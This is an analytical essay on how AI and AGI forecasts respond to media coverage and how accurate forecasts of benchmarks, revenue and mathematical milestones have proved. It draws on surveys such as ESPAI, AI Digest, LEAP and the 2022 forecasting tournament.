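The share of articles discussing AI fell after 1987, when interest in the field collapsed in an "AI winter", reached its lowest point in 1995, and rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the 30 years, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level, while complaints about slow progress became less common.

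Fast and Horvitz used the newspaper as a stand-in for public opinion because no other source went back so far. That is reasonable for a history, but it assumes a link between coverage and opinion that would have to be shown to support the attention hypothesis. Their account of 2009 also illustrates the common cause problem. Coverage rose after a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar, and they could not say what caused the rise.

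Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, combined monthly American search interest in 20 AI terms with counts of newly published AI patents from 2014 to 2023. They fitted their model on data through 2022 and tested it on 2023. Patents helped slightly in predicting searches. The typical error was 0.295 on their index, compared with 0.320 for a model that used only past searches. The uncertainty range for their model's error was 0.222 to 0.372, so the gain may be luck. Using searches to predict patents made those predictions much worse.

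This weakly supports the idea that public interest follows innovation rather than the reverse. Patents are a poor measure of visible progress, though, because the US patent office usually publishes an application about 18 months after filing. Rafe and Das also looked for a change in the relationship around milestones in 2022, such as the release of DALL-E 2, and found none that held up when compared with placebo dates.

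Search interest may also not track what people know or think. Rafe and Das report a correlation of 0.57 between their index and the share of Americans who told Pew they had heard a lot about AI, but this correlation is based on only three surveys. With three data points, two unrelated series would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 60% of the time.

Some opinions changed while coverage was growing. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and a similar number in the summer of 2023. It also found that AI's share of the news in 187 Swiss outlets had tripled over the boom. The proportion of people who found AI "not acceptable at all" in decisions rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%. The Swiss had read more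 about AI by then, but many could also have tried ChatGPT, and the survey can't separate the two influences.

Attitudes also seem to have moved more than expectations. In the Ipsos polls collected by Stanford HAI, the share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. The share who expected AI to soon profoundly change their daily lives rose by only six points. The set of countries polled changed, which may account for part of both increases. Still, using nervousness as a proxy for timelines would probably have overstated how much timelines had shifted.

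### Giving people a date

Experiments avoid the common cause problem because researchers decide at random who reads what. In one, described in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become capable of replacing workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineering to nursing, in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth read no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's.

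UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that people who read three different texts gave nearly the same answers, although the dates in the texts were up to 34 years apart. If people simply adopted the last timeline they read, the groups' answers should have differed by decades. When Menon and Zhang pooled the groups, they found that reading a text made people somewhat more worried about job losses. When they analyzed the groups separately, only the 2060 version had a significant effect, perhaps because readers found it more believable than a warning about 2026.

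This is good evidence that a single story about timelines has little effect on when the public expects AGI. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a long media boom. Menon and Zhang ran the experiment in March 2024, so even the participants who read no date had already lived through more than a year of ChatGPT coverage. One more article may have little effect on someone who has already read many. The questions were also about jobs, and someone could come to expect AGI sooner while still believing that their employer would be slow to automate.

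Short readings did not significantly change specialists' beliefs either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of people with at least a year's experience in machine learning or a master's-level understanding of it, who rated statements about AI before and after a reading. The statements concerned AI risk and how much priority it deserves, so the result bears only indirectly on timelines.

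Media coverage may influence some groups more than others. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a survey in which people with a poorer understanding of AI were more susceptible to negative media framing. It also cites a 2024 American survey in which following AI news could produce both trust and fear. If the same articles push readers in opposite directions, coverage could greatly change individual opinions without changing the average, and counting articles would not reveal these effects.

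### When forecasts become news

News outlets also cover forecasts, and other forecasters could read that coverage, such as *The Guardian*'s headline about Daniel Kokotajlo's later date. It can be reasonable to revise a forecast after learning that a well-informed person has changed their mind. But someone who had already allowed for METR's results, and then revised again because Kokotajlo had responded to them, would be mistakenly counting the same evidence twice.

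Copying on Metaculus can make this worse, since users see the community prediction before entering their own. Suppose that excitement has pulled the displayed date from 2034 to 2030 and has now passed. New forecasters privately think 2034 is right, but they give three-quarters of the weight to the number on the screen. If each batch of newcomers outweighs everyone before it, the first batch moves the date only to 2031:

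0.75 × 2030 + 0.25 × 2034 = 2031

The second batch of forecasts moves the community date to late 2031, and the third moves it to spring 2032. After three batches from people who all expect AGI in 2034, the community date is still more than a year and a half too early.

Copying also slows the initial change, because the excited forecasters who arrived when the page showed 2034 would have moved their forecasts toward that date. The swing is therefore smaller but lasts longer. This weakens the reversal test, since a shift caused by media attention could outlast the coverage by months and be mistaken for learning.

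Forecasts can also affect when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues argue that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may discourage investment. Their example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The semiconductor industry planned around that pace, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they missed it.

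The comparison is imperfect because chipmakers had a well-defined target and a fairly good idea of how to reach the next step, whereas AI companies can't make a discovery arrive on time by announcing a date for it. But they can decide how much to spend on computing power and researchers, and those decisions depend on what investors expect.

Media coverage can be a good reason to revise a forecast, which complicates the attention hypothesis. A forecaster who saw ChatGPT's fame in early 2023 and predicted a large increase in investment would have been right to move their predicted date for AGI earlier, even if the model was no better than they had expected. In the equation, *b* would then be positive even if forecasters were rational.

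Forecasts can also delay AGI. Sarma and colleagues warn that alarming forecasts may provoke regulation that changes the course of development, and the AI Futures Project used its own 2027 forecast to argue for a pause in November 2026. Its dates assume no deliberate slowdown, so a successful campaign would delay AGI without proving the forecast wrong. Sarma and colleagues also point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors at the same time. A mistaken belief could therefore spread through both groups and attract investment before outsiders could challenge it.

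### The study nobody has done

No published study appears to link the amount of AI coverage to a series of AGI forecasts. The news index that Andrews and Farboodi used in their bond study covers economic news in general, not AI. A study that tested the attention hypothesis directly would need several kinds of data:

- Individual Metaculus forecasts of the chance of AGI by fixed years, with dates and anonymous user numbers, would show whether existing forecasters revised or new ones arrived.
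- A daily count of AI articles would measure the volume of coverage. Researchers would also need to sort the articles by whether they described progress as fast or slow, much as Fast and Horvitz did with complaints about lack of progress.
- Predictions of benchmark scores, collected before each release, would make it possible to measure surprise. A high score that everyone expected should count as zero.

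Thirty releases would still be a small sample. A correlation between coverage and forecasts would have to exceed about 0.36 to be distinguishable from chance, and the overlapping releases of 2025 would raise that threshold. Researchers could learn more from the sample by looking for releases that got unusually little coverage because an election or a war filled the news that day. Such events are unrelated to how good the model is, so they help separate the effect of coverage on forecasts from the effect of surprise at the model.

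Copying would be easier to study. Metaculus could hide the community prediction from a random half of the people forecasting on the AGI question for the first time. The difference between the two halves' forecasts would show how much newcomers copy the community prediction.

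## How accurate the forecasts have been

If forecasters learn from new AI results, their revised forecasts should be more accurate than the ones they replace. Nobody can check this for AGI yet, because the questions about it are still open. But many of the same people have predicted benchmark scores, company revenue and mathematical proofs, and a good number of those predictions can now be checked.

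### What a nearer question can test

A benchmark score is evidence about someone's AGI date only if people with different dates expected different scores. Take two invented forecasters, one who expects AGI in 2030 and one who expects it in 2060, and suppose we think they are equally likely to be right. If the first gave a 30% chance to a score that AI then reached, and the second gave it 25%, our confidence in the first should rise only from 50% to about 55%:

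0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.25) ≈ 0.55

If the second forecaster had given that score a 3% chance, our confidence in the first should rise to 91%.

People can also agree about the scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Erdil has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away, and a crucial part of his disagreement with Lifland is about how well benchmarks measure progress toward it, which a benchmark score can't settle.

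How accurate forecasts look also depends on when they are graded. If someone predicts that AI will pass an exam in 2030 and it passes in 2026, the forecast was too slow, but if it hasn't passed by 2026, the forecast may still be right. Anyone who grades forecasts before their deadlines will therefore find the ones that were too slow before the ones that were too fast.

### The surveys of 2016 and 2022

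One of the best-known critiques of AI forecasting is *Through a Glass Darkly*, in which the blogger Scott Alexander in 2023 graded the first two rounds of ESPAI on 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high school history essay. The researchers surveyed in 2016 did well. Six milestones came earlier than their median date and six came later. They correctly expected the history essay in 2023. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been confident that AI would beat the best humans at the video game *Angry Birds* by then, and it hadn't.

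When Alexander graded the 2022 round, no milestone could yet have been late, because every median date was 2024 or later. Nine milestones were early and none were late, which made the researchers in that round seem to do much worse.

The other errors he found are harder to excuse. AI reached eight of the nine milestones before the start of the researchers' 90% range. Five of them came with ChatGPT, three months after the survey closed, when the researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years. The researchers also gave future dates for things AI had already done. For example, a program beat top poker players in 2019, but the 2022 survey predicted that milestone for 2027.

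Alexander suspects that many researchers choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year it is. Between the two surveys, the median date for a milestone moved three years later, half of the six years that had passed. Someone who answers "seven years" both times will look brilliant in the first survey and foolish in the second if the event happens seven years after the first. If Alexander is right, the researchers of 2016 were partly lucky.

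The 2022 researchers were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would learn to do tasks. The correlation between their predicted order and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2. That is a bad sign for forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which depend on the tasks that AI masters last.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

The people who took AI Digest's survey around the end of 2024 had an easier task, since they were forecasting only one year ahead. They also followed the field closely, and nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, though mostly five years or less. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

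| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
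| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The two near-perfect medians are weaker evidence of accuracy than they look. The FrontierMath median combines forecasts made before the o3 announcement, which were far too low, with forecasts made after it, which were somewhat too high. The RE-Bench result comes from a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Other leading models might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was too low.

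SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark on which the group overestimated scores. Epoch AI was slightly puzzled that scores stopped at 80.9%, because in its own tests various models had together solved 87% of the problems. Some respondents had started from o3's score of about 72% and reasoned that once benchmark scores begin to climb steeply, they soon approach the maximum.

Some respondents got their Cybench forecasts wrong because they guessed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of unwelcome scrutiny.

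Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. It dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that forecast can't be scored. The average squared error on the three is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show that the group forecasts badly, but these answers showed no special insight.

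The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, which respondents underestimated even though they expected AGI unusually early. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents reasoned that revenue would double or triple within a year. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew almost fivefold.

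But forecasters overestimated how much public concern would grow. In 2024, about 0.4% of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem. The forecast was 2%, a fivefold rise, but the share grew by roughly half.

Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across all seven questions, about 77% of these ranges contained the result, very close to the 80% expected. The share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench but only 58% for revenue. Fewer than two in five answers included a usable range, and the respondents who gave one may have been more careful than the rest.

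### Eighteen months of progress

In October 2026, Todd reviewed a year and a half of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters and the public most and AI experts somewhat less. He judged that company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. Several of his comparisons use LEAP, which he joined in August 2025.

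| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
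| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd chose the questions himself and graded his own forecasts along with everyone else's. In March 2025 he had published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so a finding that progress beat expectations reflects well on that article. Several of the forecasts also ran to the end of 2026, so in October they could be proven wrong only if progress had already exceeded them. Still, a forecast of 32% was far too low for a result of 94%, whatever the grading date. Todd is also frank about his own misses, and says that his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

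The programming benchmark had only 15 problems, and a test that small can exaggerate a forecasting miss. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that LEAP's experts, surveyed in November and December 2025, gave median forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, matching the 2030 forecast. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than that total.

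The time horizon forecasts look bad for a different reason. The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of the year was sensible when LEAP's survey opened in April 2026, because it meant METR's highest figure would more than double in eight months. But on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published its result for Mythos, and the forecast was only about 10% higher than that. Many panelists were forecasting something that AI could nearly do already, like the researchers who gave a future date for winning at poker. Unlike those researchers, the panelists who answered before 8 May had no published figure to look up.

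### The mathematics nobody expected

Forecasters made their largest error about mathematics. Todd reports that the median researcher in the December 2024 round of ESPAI expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of those problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

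On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs.

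Mathematicians were surprised too, so ignorance of mathematics doesn't fully explain the researchers' error. After OpenAI released solutions to more than a hundred other problems on 6 October, Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected comments from mathematicians. One contributor, Tim Santens, had considered one of the results "complete science fiction".

Other groups had forecast similar milestones. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked for the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) required AI to work alone and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Another Metaculus question, listed on the page of isinlor's question (2020), counted a solution by a human or a machine.

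| Forecast made | Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | ESPAI | AI proves theorems fit for top journals | 2066 |
| 2022 | ESPAI | AI proves theorems fit for top journals | 2037 |
| December 2024 | ESPAI | AI solves a major open problem | About 2054 |
| January 2025 | Metaculus (14 users) | AI alone solves a Millennium problem | December 2033 |
| August–September 2025 | LEAP experts | AI solves or helps solve a Millennium problem | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
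| November 2025 | Metaculus (61 users) | Anyone solves the next Millennium problem | September 2031 |
| June 2026 | Metaculus (17 users) | AI alone solves a Millennium problem | December 2035 |

Missing by 28 years sounds worse than giving an event a 10% chance, but the two are similarly surprising. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this one alone doesn't show that LEAP's experts were wrong. They also disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave it at least a 50% chance of happening by 2030, and another quarter gave it 10% or less. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

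Some of the caution came from the Clay Institute's prize rules. Several LEAP panelists pointed out that the institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, which made an official solution by 2027 almost impossible. That could justify a low forecast for 2027, but hardly the 20% forecast for 2030.

In their written reasons, panelists who gave low chances noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, which turned out to be a poor guide to what machines would do. Some quoted the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Those who gave high chances often cited Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, who said in January 2025 that his company, working with mathematicians, was 12 to 18 months from solving a Millennium problem. People later identified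 the problem as Navier–Stokes. His estimate was off by about two months, though a rival company reached the goal first.

Between January 2025 and June 2026, Metaculus users' forecast for a solution by AI working alone moved the wrong way, to a date two years later, and the chance they gave of a solution before 2030 fell from 39% to 27%. If they had spread that 39% evenly over the five years, the passage of time would explain more than half of the drop. The rest suggests that this very small group hadn't learned much from a year and a half of rapid progress in mathematics.

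### Forecasts that were too fast

Other forecasts were too early. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. The following April, the best published model could complete software tasks only up to about an hour and a half long with an 80% success rate. Researchers surveyed in the 2016 ESPAI expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021, but in 2023 none could.

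*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, also predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. Lifland and colleagues, whose group wrote the scenario, estimated in August 2026 that AI had progressed at 70–90% of the pace it described. At 75%, an event that the scenario placed a year after publication would come four months late. They consider their biggest error to be expecting more public concern about AI than there was, as AI Digest's respondents also did. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of around $65 billion.

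Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while". Forecasters who greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics could still be right about the economy, because companies take time to reorganize around a new technology.

Nor are forecasters always too cautious about technology in general. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve. This is how likely the two groups thought the AI results that actually occurred:

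| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in green technology. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Their forecasts for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air were even further off. Specialists expected these machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but they captured 0.01 million.

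Superforecasters were less accurate than the other group on AI and more accurate on climate technology, as one would expect of people who generally predict less change. Over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, so the AI results alone do not show that superforecasters are worse forecasters. The AI underestimates are concentrated in mathematics, programming and revenue, so it would be wrong to correct for them by moving every AI forecast earlier.

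### Whether reacting to news improves a forecast

No one seems to have compared forecasters' accuracy by how much they revise. The closest evidence is the survey around o3, which supports reacting to news, since people who had seen the new scores predicted FrontierMath results much more accurately than those who hadn't. The person who wrote Epoch AI's analysis had also seen o3 but overestimated progress, expecting the FrontierMath score to be clearly above 50% by the end of 2025, and later blamed the error partly on making too much of that one model.

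Alexander describes how Metaculus users moved their forecast for weakly general AI from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. They then added back about 15 years for no obvious reason. In April 2022 the forecast date fell sharply again, after Google published a paper on its language model PaLM. The paper drew little public attention, but several users said it had convinced them that larger models would keep improving.

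Alexander thought the first drop was an overreaction. But the forecast on the same question was 2027 in October 2025, so reversing that drop now looks like the bigger mistake. This only compares one forecast with another, and the later one could also be wrong.

News may also help by prompting people to rethink their forecasts. Kokotajlo, whom Alexander quotes, said he hadn't forecast on the question for two years before he returned to it in April and May 2022. He revised his forecast after the news, but he said that most of the change came from building better models of the problem, and that "splashy events" often prompt people to do that.

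In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters didn't beat a formula that continued the existing trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the formula either. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that the formula had an advantage because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. But following the trend would also have helped with AI, which was changing quickly. Todd says many of his early forecasts were too slow because he chose numbers halfway between the old trend and the faster one since 2024, unsure whether the faster progress would last.

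### From benchmarks to AGI dates

Skill at predicting benchmarks doesn't seem to go with a particular view about AGI. Among AI Digest's respondents, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but they were no more accurate. Their average accuracy score on the benchmarks was −0.014, against +0.059 for those who expected it later, on a scale where higher is better and individuals ranged from about −6 to 2. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how much long-run risk of catastrophe people saw.

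It is also unclear how much an error about a benchmark should change an AGI date. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks by 2030 and AGI to arrive by 2050, which were four and 24 years away. If AI reaches the software milestone in 2028, it will have taken half as long as expected. If the experts were wrong only about that step, their AGI date should move two years earlier, to 2048. If they misjudged the speed of progress as a whole, the entire 24 years should be halved, moving the date to 2038. The ten-year difference depends on what happens after the milestone, which no benchmark result so far has tested.

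One question in the 2022 tournament comes close to testing AGI forecasts directly: whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favor the specialists by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 and will barely help readers decide whose forecasts for the 2040s to believe.
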